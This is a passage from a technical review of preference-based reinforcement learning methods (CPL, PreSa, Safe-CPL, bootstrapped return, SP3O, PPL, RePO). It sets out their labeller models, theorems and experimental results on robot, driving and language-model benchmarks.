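On Door Open, CPL did much worse than imitating the recordings without using any labels. P-IQL also did worse than imitation there, so the problem is not unique to methods that learn a policy directly.

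### Credit for individual actions

Taranovic and colleagues attribute the difficulty to credit assignment, or working out which actions made a segment good. Comparisons constrain only a segment's total score, but the agent has to choose one action at a time. In the earlier example, the preferred segment had action probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, or of 0.4 and 1, have the same product and therefore the same loss. According to the convergence theorem, unlimited comparisons would remove this ambiguity, but 50 comparisons of 64-step segments leave much of it.

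PAWS learns an advantage function from the comparisons, adds up the advantages in each segment, and then imitates whole segments, giving more weight to those with higher totals. Every action in a segment gets the same weight. When the researchers instead weighted each action by its own estimated advantage, average success with 500 labels fell from 78% to between 63% and 67%.

The recordings suited this approach because they came from four policies of different quality, so a segment with some good actions usually had good actions throughout. Hejna's team had added independent noise to each action, which mixes good and bad actions within a segment. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that weighting single actions would probably work better on such data, but they consider their own data more realistic, for example where people of different skill control a robot remotely. The comparison therefore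 shows that CPL's results depend heavily on how the recordings were made, not that CPL is worse in general.

*Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* applies contrastive preference learning to a different problem, learning from recorded data that contains few rewards. Value functions learned from such data can greatly overestimate the value of situations that rarely appear in it, so the method avoids estimating one directly.

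### Adding safety labels

A labeller can prefer one drive to another even when both are unsafe. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) therefore uses both comparisons of how well segments do the task and labels for whether each segment is safe. Its method, PreSa, first released in December 2025, trains on the comparisons with the reference-policy version of the CPL loss and adds a constraint based on the safety labels.

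The constraint uses each segment's score, again a sum of log-ratios between the learned policy and a reference policy. PreSa subtracts the average score of all segments and applies the logistic function to get the probability that the segment is safe. A segment that scores 2 above the average has a 0.88 probability of being safe. The average probability of the correct label must reach a threshold δ. During training, a multiplier on the constraint increases when this average is below δ and decreases when it is above. The constraint makes safe behaviour more likely without a separate model of costs.

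In a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the safety cost from 2.21 to 0.72, which is below the safety limit of 1. The reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. The next table shows average results on three sets of simulated tasks, with 10,000 comparisons per task. Safe RLHF learns separate reward and cost models before running reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | PreSa: reward | PreSa: cost | Safe RLHF: reward | Safe RLHF: cost |
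|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym, 10 tasks | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.50 |
| BulletGym, 4 tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.71 |
| MetaDrive, 3 tasks | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.28 |

PreSa stayed within the limit on 14 of these 17 tasks. Safe RLHF did so on five, one of them exactly at the limit. PreSa's better compliance came with a lower reward, especially in BulletGym.

These tests don't use regret-based labels, although the CPL loss assumes them. Gong and colleagues generated the comparisons from each segment's total reward, arguing that optimal advantages are a reshaped version of the rewards and lead to the same policy. But two reward functions can share an optimal policy and still rank short segments differently, as the two-step walks towards and away from the goal show. The mismatch may be small in tasks with frequent, informative rewards, but it could make the learned policy short-sighted.

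PreSa, CPL and Safe RLHF were also compared using human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Human evaluators, who did not know which method had produced each policy, judged 85% of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77% for CPL and 63% for Safe RLHF. Each method produced about 30 drives per task, so PreSa's lead over CPL amounts to two or three drives in each. The CPL policy learned from one overall comparison per pair, without the separate safety labels that PreSa used, so the test is better evidence of the value of those labels than of how the two algorithms compare.

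### Finding shared safety rules in a crowd's preferences

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (May 2026) tries to learn what is safe from people's preferences without asking them about safety. It assumes that people want different things from an agent, such as different destinations or speeds, but agree on what is dangerous. The aim is to apply this shared view of danger to a new task whose reward function leaves out safety.

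The CPL version of the method, Safe-CPL, works in two stages. In the first, an encoder network converts a set of comparisons from one person into a short list of numbers, z, that summarises that person's goals. A policy network takes z as an extra input, and both networks train together on the CPL loss. This produces a range of skills, each suited to a certain kind of person, and each of which should avoid what everyone considers dangerous. In the second stage, the skills stay fixed, and a second policy learns to choose a value of z at every step to maximise the reward for a new task.

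The table shows averages over six simulated tasks. A reward of 1 matches a method with access to the true safety rules, and a cost of 1 matches an agent that ignores safety.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the true safety rules | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Equal mix of task reward and a reward learned from the crowd | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned with a partial-return model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
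| Skills learned with CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Safe-CPL and the same method with skills learned through partial return both removed nearly all of the safety cost. Each learned from simulated labels that matched its own preference model. The benefit therefore seems to come from restricting the agent to approved skills, whichever preference model produced them. CPL's advantage here is practical, because it learns the skills from comparisons alone, while the partial-return version also needs recorded trajectories and a round of reinforcement learning.

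The method depends on people agreeing about safety. Randomly flipping some of the labels made safety worse but hardly changed the task reward. Another test used a very simple language task with one question and three kinds of answer, each of which could be safe or harmful. The method avoided harmful answers entirely and earned a task reward of 0.75, while an agent trained on the task reward alone earned 0.95 with a safety cost of 0.24.

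## Labellers who do not know the best behaviour

The regret model assumes that labellers can judge how far a segment falls short of optimal, which requires at least a rough idea of the best action in every state along the way. Assmus and colleagues object that a labeller may not know the optimal policy. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, by Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy, adds that people build AI systems partly to make decisions they can't make well themselves.

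### Three gaps in what labellers know

Suppose a van at a junction can reach its depot in two steps over a bridge or in three steps by a ring road. Each step has a reward of −1, and the van can turn round. A van on the bridge is one step from the depot, so V\* there is −1. A labeller might still treat the bridge as if its value were −4, for any of these reasons:

- **Not knowing the best action.** The labeller has a correct map but hasn't noticed that the bridge is the shorter way, and assumes that the van should go back and take the ring road.
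- **False beliefs about the environment.** The labeller thinks the road beyond the bridge is closed.
- **Expecting the agent to stay imperfect.** The labeller knows the bridge is best but has watched this van dither there, and expects it to need four more steps.

More time to think might help with the first problem, and a correct map would fix the second. The labeller who expects dithering isn't making a mistake, but is predicting what this van will do rather than judging what a perfect driver could do. Recommending the ring road may be good advice while the van drives badly, but bad advice once it improves. All three labellers can give the same answers, so a learning system can't tell from the comparisons alone which reason lies behind them.

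### Bootstrapped return

Marklund and Van Roy propose a preference model that doesn't need to know which gap is present. Its score is the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the labeller's own estimate of the return still to come:

f(σ) = partial return + V(end state)

The expected-return formula of 2022 has the same form but uses the true V\*, whereas V here can be any function of the state, however wrong. The learning system fits two functions to the comparisons, one for r and one for V, using the usual logistic rule and cross-entropy loss. It doesn't have to solve the task or use the environment's dynamics until it derives a policy from the learned rewards.

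The theory rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function captures the labeller's preferences between endless futures. The labeller prefers the future with the higher average reward per step and, if the averages are equal, the one that gains more reward along the way. The second is that the labeller imagines one policy and one set of transition probabilities, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future that begins with it and continues as they imagine. The imagined policy and probabilities may be wrong, but the long-run behaviour they produce must not depend on the starting state. This excludes a labeller who thinks one wrong step could trap the agent in a bad state permanently.

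From these axioms, Marklund and Van Roy prove what they call the Alignment Theorem. It has two parts:

1. Some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the labeller's choices between segments.
2. In any pair that does so, r expresses the labeller's true preferences between futures.

The proof of the second part uses pairs of segments that end in the same state. V adds the same amount to both, so only the rewards affect the choice. These comparisons show which steps have the highest and lowest rewards. To place another step between them, one can compare a long segment that repeats it with a long segment that mixes the best and worst steps. If the labeller prefers the mixture when 70% of its steps are the best kind, but prefers the repeated step when only 60% are, the unknown reward lies between 60% and 70% of the way from the lowest reward to the highest. The mixture serves the same purpose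 as a gamble between the best and worst steps, so the argument works even if the labeller never makes mistakes.

This determines the rewards up to a scale and a constant. The constant is harmless when futures are endless because it also applies to the absorbing state. A developer who wants the absorbing state to have zero reward must therefore subtract that state's learned reward from all the other rewards, or the agent may avoid finishing.

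The theorem's proof uses segments of unlimited length, including sequences that the environment could never produce, such as the same step onto the bridge many times in a row. With logistic noise, short segments can be enough. V must also stay the same from one comparison to the next, so a labeller can be wrong about the bridge as long as their view of it doesn't change.

### A road that the labeller thinks is closed

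In the van example, the labeller wrongly believes that the road beyond the bridge is closed, and no clip shows the van using that road.

| Position | True V\* | Value the labeller believes |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | −2 | −3 |
| Bridge | −1 | −4 |
| First stop on the ring road | −2 | −2 |

The next table gives the probability that the labeller chooses the first segment when they judge by bootstrapped return and when they judge by regret. Both calculations use the false values.

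| First segment | Second segment | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction to bridge | Junction to ring road | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Junction to bridge and back | Junction to ring road and back | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bridge to junction | Ring road to junction | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Suppose the labeller judges by regret, and the learning system uses the regret model with the correct map. The labeller's answers imply that turning back on the bridge is no mistake. On the correct map, this is true only if the last step to the depot has a reward of −4 or less. The system therefore infers that the labeller strongly dislikes an open stretch of road, and the agent takes the ring road. A method that learns a policy directly, such as CPL, would copy the mistake too, because it doesn't use a map.

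Now suppose the labeller judges by bootstrapped return, and the system models the labeller that way. The labeller has no preference between the two returns to the junction, so those two steps have equal rewards. The round trips also have equal total rewards, so the step onto the bridge must have the same reward as the step onto the ring road. The labeller's preference for the ring road must therefore come from V, which is 2 lower on the bridge. If the system assumes that the unseen last step has the same reward as the others, an agent with the correct map will cross the bridge.

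The other two models can't fit the answers of this second labeller. Regrets add up along a segment, so a regret model that fit the answers about single steps would predict 0.12 for the round trips, where the labeller has no preference. If the three comparisons are equally common, the partial return model's best fit makes the step onto the ring road about 1.1 better than the step onto the bridge. With −1 for each remaining step, this just outweighs the ring road's extra step. If round trips made up most of the data, the difference would fall to about 0.8 and the agent would cross the bridge.

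The bootstrapped model therefore separates goals from beliefs here, but only an agent that knows more about the roads than the labeller will benefit.

### When labeller and learner use different models

Marklund and Van Roy work out which learning model recovers suitable rewards from unlimited comparisons of each kind. For labels based on regret, they assume the agent knows the true transition probabilities.

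| How the labeller judges | Learning with partial return | Learning with regret | Learning with bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the other models in every row. It handles partial-return labels by setting V to zero everywhere, and it handles labels based on correct regret by treating the advantages as rewards.

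The failures in the last row can occur without false beliefs. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state worth −1. The labeller prefers the first segment with probability 0.82, and a system that assumes partial return will tend to learn that the first action has the higher reward. If the actions can also lead to other states, the result depends on which outcomes the segments show.

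Bootstrapped return does not correct for false beliefs when labels are based on regret. In the van example, it would fit the regret-based answers by making the step onto the bridge worse by 2 than the step onto the ring road, and the step back off the bridge better by 2 than the step back off the ring road. The claim that the model separates goals from beliefs therefore holds only if labellers do not fully allow for where a segment started.

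A clip of the van driving from the bridge to the depot could help, depending on whether the labeller judges the result or the decision. If they judge the result, they see the van go from a position they thought was worth −4 to the depot, with a reward of −1 for the step, and score the step +3. With these scores as rewards, the bridge route totals −2 + 3 = 1 and the ring road totals 0, so the agent crosses the bridge. The labeller's values act as the potential in reward shaping, which preserves the best policy even if the potential is badly wrong. But if the labeller judges the decision by their expectation that the van would get stuck, the step scores −1. The bridge route then totals −3, and the agent avoids it.

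False beliefs are therefore more dangerous when labellers judge decisions, as the regret model assumes, than when they judge results. In practice, many people who saw the clip would realise that the road was open. Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension that models such changes of mind.

### Recovering the same goal from two sets of beliefs

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* includes a test with two simulated labellers and a robot on a 5-by-5 grid. Both want the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, where it gets a reward of 1 per step, compared with 0 everywhere else. One correctly believes that walls stop the robot. The other believes that a robot leaving one side of the grid reappears on the opposite side, and so thinks every corner is close to the goal.

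The labellers compared random walks of length 3, choosing between them according to the bootstrapped model with logistic noise. Their different beliefs led to different choices, but the system recovered the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 rewards, and more than eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected from people in 2022.

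The researchers had made the test harder by removing pairs that ended in the same cell. They then multiplied one labeller's values by 2, 4 and 8, which slowed learning considerably because differences in V outweighed differences in reward. Using only pairs with a common end state removed this problem. A developer could do the same with human labellers if suitable clips exist. The test doesn't show how well the method works with people, because its labellers followed the model exactly and never changed their beliefs.

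### SP3O and the policy on the screen

The bootstrapped model leaves open which future the labeller imagines. Assmus and colleagues assume that labellers predict how the agent they are watching would continue. In SP3O (Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization), released in August 2026, the score of a segment of L steps is

f(σ) = discounted rewards of the first L − 1 steps + γ^(L−1) Q̂(last state, last action)

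Q̂ is the labeller's estimate of the Q-value under the reference policy, which is the policy that produced the segment. The estimate can be wrong by up to ν in either direction. Assmus and colleagues place this model between partial return and regret. It looks past the end of the segment, but the labeller only has to understand what happens under the policy being judged, and can pick up some of that from the clips. (The paper prints the regret formula with a sign reversed, so that worse segments would win, but SP3O doesn't use it.)

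SP3O trains a policy without a reward model or a value network:

1. Run the reference policy and cut its trajectories into segments.
2. Pair segments at random. They can start in different states.
3. Collect several answers for each pair and convert the share p that favours the first segment into a score gap, D = log[p / (1 − p)]. If 40 out of 50 answers favour it, D is 1.39.
4. Update the policy several times on these pairs, then make it the new reference policy and start again.

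Leaving out a safeguard against large changes, each update lowers

loss = −average of [D × Π π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) × Π π_prev(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]

The first product runs over the first segment and the second product over the second segment. π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference policy and π_prev is the policy before the current update. The update makes the actions in the first segment more likely if D is positive and less likely if D is negative. Only the first segment affects the direction of the update, so the researchers use every pair in both orders. The safeguard, taken from PPO, limits how much the policy gains from moving a probability ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2.

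Assmus and colleagues prove that when the current policy equals the reference policy and Q̂ is exact, this approach gives the right direction of improvement for the whole task. They also bound the error in estimating a policy's value from segments with N steps in total. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

1/(1 − γ) × √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) ν

Longer segments increase the first term, because the same viewing time covers fewer of them. They also shrink the second term, because the labeller's forecast comes later and is discounted more. With γ = 0.99, the forecast error has a weight of 0.96 for 5-step segments and 0.61 for 50-step segments, while the first term is about three times as large for the 50-step segments.

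### What the SP3O experiments tested

The main experiments used three simulated robots, Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. SP3O learned from segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps, while three other methods (Online DPO, P3O and ZPG) learned from complete trajectories. The researchers ran each method for 100 policy updates and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. With the longest episodes, at least one version of SP3O did better than all three other methods on every robot. SP3O's performance improved with episode length on Ant and Swimmer and stayed level on HalfCheetah. Of the other methods, only Online DPO improved with episode length, and only on Ant.

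A further test on HalfCheetah, with 4,000 seeds, varied the viewing budget from one sixteenth of the original to twice the original. The best segment length increased with the budget, as the error bound predicts.

Assmus and colleagues simulated the labels instead of collecting them from people. For Q̂, they used the rewards that the agent actually went on to collect in the same run, cut off at the same distance ahead for both segments. They matched the number of steps in the clips across methods so that SP3O would not get more information, but each of its labels also reflected what happened after the clip. The results show that the algorithm works well when it is given good forecasts, but the experiments didn't test whether people can make such forecasts or whether they judge segments this way.

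SP3O also needs far more answers than people could give. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step segments, each update used the equivalent of 900 pairs with 50 answers each, which comes to 4.5 million answers over a full run. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that it needs many labels and suggest using AI feedback or a learned preference model instead.

They also trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while Online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations of up to 64 tokens. SP3O reduced toxicity more than Online DPO for the same amount of change to the model, and about as much as P3O. When continuations grew to 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O learned faster and the other two learned more slowly. But an automatic classifier chose the preferred sentence by scoring the toxicity of each sentence alone, so the labels left out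 the forecast of what might come next, which distinguishes SP3O's preference model from partial return.

### The case for regret

Recognising a good decision can be much easier than finding one, as when a chess player sees at once that a move they missed is brilliant. In the delivery study by Knox and colleagues, regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, even though the best route was usually hard to find. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that following regret "need not be laborious", since people in their control groups tended towards it without training. They suggest teaching labellers to judge regret by quick intuition rather than calculation, but haven't tested this.

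Replacing regret with another preference model doesn't remove the need to estimate the future if the new model also counts what happens after a segment ends. Under bootstrapped return, the labeller's estimate can be wrong but must be consistent. SP3O requires a forecast of how an imperfect agent will act, which may be harder than judging its last move. A chess teacher can easily identify a beginner's blunder, but would find it hard to predict the beginner's next ten moves.

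Regret-based labels also contain more useful information when the labeller is an expert. They can show directly which actions to take, whereas an agent that has learned rewards from bootstrapped return still needs a map or experience of the environment to find a good policy. Regret is therefore better suited to tasks where the labeller knows more than the agent, and bootstrapped return to tasks where the agent knows more.

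### Which evidence separates the models

Much of the evidence against the partial return model shows only that people look ahead, which is consistent with all the alternatives to that model. Marklund and Van Roy point out that Christiano and colleagues had already observed in 2017 that rewards learned with the partial return model reflected anticipated events as well as current ones.

A more informative test is whether people allow for a segment's starting point, because regret includes the start state's value and the other two models don't. In the 2022 delivery data, people gave that value about half the weight that regret requires. But Knox and colleagues had taught them the rules, so this is weak evidence about labellers with false beliefs. The control groups in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' later experiments mostly compared segments with the same start state, so their data don't help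 here. The researchers leave the bootstrapped model to future work.

Researchers could test the models by telling some participants, falsely, that the road beyond the bridge is closed. All participants would then compare two vans heading to the junction, one leaving the bridge and the other leaving the ring road. Under bootstrapped return, the false belief should make no difference, because both segments have the same reward and end state. Under regret, participants who believe the road is closed should prefer the van that leaves the bridge, while those who know it is open should prefer the van that leaves the ring road.

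## Taking account of the policy that produced the behaviour

Comparison datasets often mix recordings from several sources, such as early and late versions of an agent, different language models, or people of varying skill. Cho and colleagues argued in 2025 that a learning system that ignores the source can mistake poor skill for bad luck. Their method, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), labels each segment with the policy that produced it. Kim and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in June 2026.

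### Bad luck or bad driving

Suppose a van at a junction can take a mountain road or a valley road, and the total reward depends on the driver:

| Driver | Mountain road | Valley road |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 20 | 10 |
| Unskilled | 0 | 10 |

Each clip ends just after the junction. The labeller knows both drivers and judges each clip by how well its driver will probably do from there, so they prefer the mountain road for the skilled driver and the valley road for the unskilled one.

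If the data doesn't identify the driver, the same choice of road sometimes wins and sometimes loses. A system trained on that data could treat the mountain road as icy, giving any driver a random result of 20 or 0. If each driver appears in half the clips, the road then seems to be worth 10 on average, no better than the valley. If the unskilled driver appears in three quarters of them, it seems to be worth 5, and the system will avoid it. A system trained on data that identifies the drivers can infer that the mountain road is worth 20 to a good one.

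Cho and colleagues call this problem likelihood mismatch, and say that contrastive preference learning (CPL) suffers from it because it treats every segment as if the optimal policy had produced it. This criticism is only partly fair, because in the 2022 model Q\* is calculated as if optimal behaviour follows an action, whoever took it. A labeller who follows that model prefers the mountain road for both drivers, because entering it is the right decision, and so never gives the conflicting answers. CPL's convergence theorem also holds for any mixture of sources that covers the relevant actions. The problem arises when labellers predict what the agent on the screen will do next, as SP3O assumes they do.

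### Regret under the behaviour policy

PPL changes the definition of regret to match such labellers. If π is the behaviour policy, the regret of an action is

regret(s,a) = V\*(s) − Q^π(s,a)

This is the 2022 regret plus the cost of the mistakes that π will make later:

V\*(s) − Q^π(s,a) = [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)] + [Q\*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a)]

At the junction, the two definitions disagree about one clip:

| Clip | 2022 regret | PPL regret |
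|---|---|---|
| Skilled driver, mountain road | 0 | 0 |
| Skilled driver, valley road | 10 | 10 |
| Unskilled driver, mountain road | 0 | 20 |
| Unskilled driver, valley road | 10 | 10 |

The difference grows when PPL adds up the regrets in a segment, because a later mistake counts again at every earlier step. Suppose an agent in the grid world always makes two good moves and then steps away from the goal, which lowers its return by 2. The 2022 definition gives these three moves a regret of 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, while PPL's gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, because the agent's policy was already going to make the mistake when it took the first two moves. If the agent makes the same mistake first and then plays perfectly, both definitions give 2.

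To train a policy directly, Cho and colleagues use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In that setting, each step on which an agent follows π instead of the optimal policy costs α times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their action probabilities. They prove that the total cost is

Q\*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = α D(s,a)

where D(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of these divergences over all later steps. The score of an action, its negated regret, is then

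α [log π\*(a|s) − D(s,a)]

CPL uses only the first term. The second lowers the score of a good action if the policy that took it is likely to choose badly afterwards. For example, suppose α and γ are 1, the optimal policy picks the better of two actions with probability 0.9, and a poor policy picks it half the time. Each later choice of this kind lowers the poor policy's score by 0.51. With six such choices left, its good action scores log 0.9 − 6 × 0.51 = −3.17. A bad action by the optimal policy scores log 0.1 = −2.30. PPL therefore ranks the poor policy's good action below the optimal policy's bad one, whereas CPL ranks it above.

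### Training with policy labels

PPL replaces π\* with the policy it is training, π_θ, and puts the scores of the two segments into the usual logistic loss. Training raises the preferred segment's score by making its actions more likely and bringing π_θ closer to the policy that produced it, and lowers the rejected segment's score by doing the opposite. Cho and colleagues call the part of the loss that compares policies contrastive KL regularisation.

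An exact calculation of D would require running the behaviour policy forward from every step. PPL instead uses the next L steps of the recorded segment as a single sample:

D(s_t,a_t) ≈ (1/L) Σ log [π(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}) / π_θ(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})]

The sum runs from l = 1 to L. With L = 0 the method becomes CPL.

In this approximation, the behaviour policy's probabilities don't depend on π_θ, so they only add a constant to the score gap for each pair. The constant changes how strongly a comparison affects training, but not which actions the comparison makes more likely. The paper's appendix also gives a version that compares whole action distributions. In that version, the label can move π_θ towards what the behaviour policy usually does in a state, even if the recorded action was unusual.

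If the behaviour policy is unknown, PPL uses a pseudo-label, which assumes that the policy was certain to take each recorded action, so the term log π is zero. Most actions in a long segment then count about twice, once directly and once through the averages for the L steps before them. This is close to running CPL with α doubled, so the pseudo-label can't correct for differences between sources.

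### PPL against CPL

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the six MetaWorld robot-arm tasks from the CPL experiments, but made new recordings. One kind of dataset came from a policy that succeeded about half the time, and the other also included a policy that succeeded 20% of the time. The table averages the success rates, in per cent, over the six tasks:

| Recordings | Comparisons | Imitating preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
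|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | All pairs | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One policy | One per segment | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Two policies | All pairs | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Two policies | One per segment | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL did better than CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and better than P-IQL in 14. Bin Picking alone accounts for about ten points of each average gap between PPL and CPL.

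PPL already led CPL by 17 to 21 points when all the recordings came from one policy, so most of its lead cannot come from distinguishing between policies. Adding a second policy increased the lead by only five or six points. On the two datasets of original CPL recordings, PPL averaged 65.0% and 63.1%, about the same as CPL's 64.0% and 61.9%.

CPL did surprisingly poorly on the new recordings, worse on average than imitating the preferred segments. The new data include the steps after each success, which the CPL researchers had cut, and Cho and colleagues say their labels may be noisier. They also ran CPL without dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting, although they had used it to reproduce CPL's original results. Any of these changes could have hurt CPL more than PPL.

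Replacing the true policy labels with pseudo-labels tests more directly whether knowing the policy helps. This reduced PPL's performance only slightly when the data came from one source, but substantially when it came from two. This is the best evidence in the paper that policy labels are useful for mixed data.

The preference labels came from a trained expert's value estimates, broadly following the procedure Hejna and colleagues used for CPL. The labels therefore appear to measure regret relative to optimal behaviour, as CPL assumes, rather than regret under the behaviour policy. If so, PPL outperformed CPL even though the labels fitted CPL's preference model better than PPL's.

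An agent that collects its own data knows which policy produced it, so labelling the data by policy requires no extra work. In this setting, PPL did about as well on five tasks as PEBBLE, an established method that learns a reward function. PPL used 8.8% as many parameters and skipped PEBBLE's initial exploration phase. However, Cho and colleagues found that results depended heavily on which pairs the system chose for comparison.

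### RePO: regret for language models

Kim and colleagues call their method Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO). (*RePO* (2025) describes an unrelated method with the same name.) A state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action adds the next piece of text, and the behaviour policy μ is the language model that wrote the response.

The original argument about chance doesn't carry over, because adding a piece of text to a prompt has only one possible result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and argue instead from psychology that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done. In their poster's example, action A earns 2 when 3 was possible, and action B earns 1 when the alternative was 0. Regret therefore favours B, even though A earns more. The example explains the theory well, but Kim and colleagues didn't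 test it on people.

RePO's score has the same form as PPL's, except that it measures the first term against a reference model:

α [log (π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) − D(s,a)]

As in PPL, this closed form contains only policies, so training needs no reward model. RePO replaces π\* with the model it is training and estimates D from the rest of the response. For a response with T steps, the total score is

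α Σ_t [log (π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)) + (1/(T−t)) Σ_l log (π_θ(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}) / μ(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}))]

where l runs from 1 to T − t. The scores of the two responses go into the usual logistic loss. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the score has only the first logarithm. The second vanishes if the model being trained also wrote the responses.

The second term mainly gives more weight to later text. In a response of 100 tokens, with each token as a step, the first token's log-probability under π_θ has a weight of 1, the 50th token's has a weight of 1.7 and the last token's has a weight of 6.2. The probabilities from μ again add only a constant to the gap between two responses. RePO_det, a version for unknown behaviour policies, drops these probabilities, so it pushes the model in the same direction as RePO for every pair and differs only in how much weight it gives each pair.

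### RePO's results

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. For general chat, four other Qwen models each answered 16,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred response, and a random one of the other three the rejected response. For mathematics, a single Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, producing about 63,000 pairs.

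The table includes KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from separate good and bad examples and uses a theory of how people weigh gains and losses. The first two benchmarks measure win rates as judged by a GPT model, and the other three measure the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

| Model | Benchmark | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO_det |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
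| 1.7B | Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| 1.7B | GSM8K | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 1.7B | MATH | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| 1.7B | Minerva | 16.9 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 25.7 |
| 4B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 32.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 51.7 |
| 4B | Arena-Hard | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| 4B | GSM8K | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| 4B | MATH | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 65.7 |
| 4B | Minerva | 27.2 | 25.7 | 22.4 | 23.5 |

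RePO beat DPO by 4 to 22 points in chat, but its results were much closer to KTO's. With the 4B model, KTO beat RePO on Arena-Hard and on all five mathematics benchmarks.

The gains in mathematics are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues tuned only RePO and RePO_det for this task, and trained them with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. The paper also reports two scores for DPO with the 4B model on MATH, 56.7 and 63.7, so RePO's lead there is either 8.9 or 1.8 points.

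When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on data written by Qwen models, a different family, RePO_det also raised its MATH score, from 42.2% to 46.5%, while DPO lowered it to 34.6%. On GSM8K, RePO_det lowered the score slightly, from 82.0% to 80.4%.

### Unfinished solutions

Kim and colleagues also claim that regret inherently tends to rate unfinished solutions below finished ones. To test this, they cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added about 31,500 pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the shortened one. The extra pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score from 72.6% to 77.7% with the smaller model and from 85.2% to 88.6% with the larger one. RePO's scores changed by less than half a point. These results fit the claim, but DPO's low learning rate may also have left it undertrained, in which case any extra training would have helped.

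The proof of the claim appears to contain a sign error. The claim is supposed to hold whenever the behaviour policy is closer to the optimal policy than to the reference model. Suppose the behaviour policy is the optimal policy. It chooses between two reasoning steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5, and both the policy and the reference model assign probability 1 to the final answer. With α = 1, the expected regret is −0.37 at the unfinished stage and 0 at the end, so the unfinished solution has the lower regret, contrary to the claim.

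### Four quantities called regret

The example also shows that regret can be negative in RePO, which is impossible under the 2022 definition. RePO's V\* subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so an action can have negative regret if the optimal policy makes it more likely than the reference model does.

| Work | Behaviour assumed after the action | What values include besides reward | Regret of an optimal action |
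|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues, 2022 | Optimal | Nothing | Always 0 |
| CPL | Optimal | A bonus for randomness | Can be positive if several actions are good |
| PPL | The behaviour policy | A bonus for randomness | Also rises with expected later mistakes |
| RePO | The behaviour policy | A penalty for leaving the reference model | Can be positive or negative |

Evidence that people follow the 2022 model therefore doesn't automatically support PPL or RePO.

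### Knowledge of the behaviour policy

Like CPL, both newer methods work without a reward function or a model of the environment, but unlike CPL, they need the probability that each behaviour policy gave to its recorded actions. This is easy to save when a program generates the data. RePO needs one number for each token, which Kim and colleagues recorded as the Qwen models generated their answers.

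Older datasets often lack this information. It also isn't available in a usable form when a person wrote the response or steered the robot, since nobody can list the probabilities of everything that person might have done. Developers then have to use pseudo-labels or estimate the policy from the recordings. Pseudo-labels reduce RePO's performance only a little on most benchmarks, but they greatly reduce PPL's performance on mixed recordings, the data it was designed for.

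### Better scores and human judgment

These results don't test Knox's 2023 hypothesis that annotators judge by regret, because neither paper trained on human judgments. Even human labels for RePO's main datasets couldn't have distinguished the 2022 regret model from partial return, since both models predict the same preferences between complete responses to the same prompt when the response ends the task.

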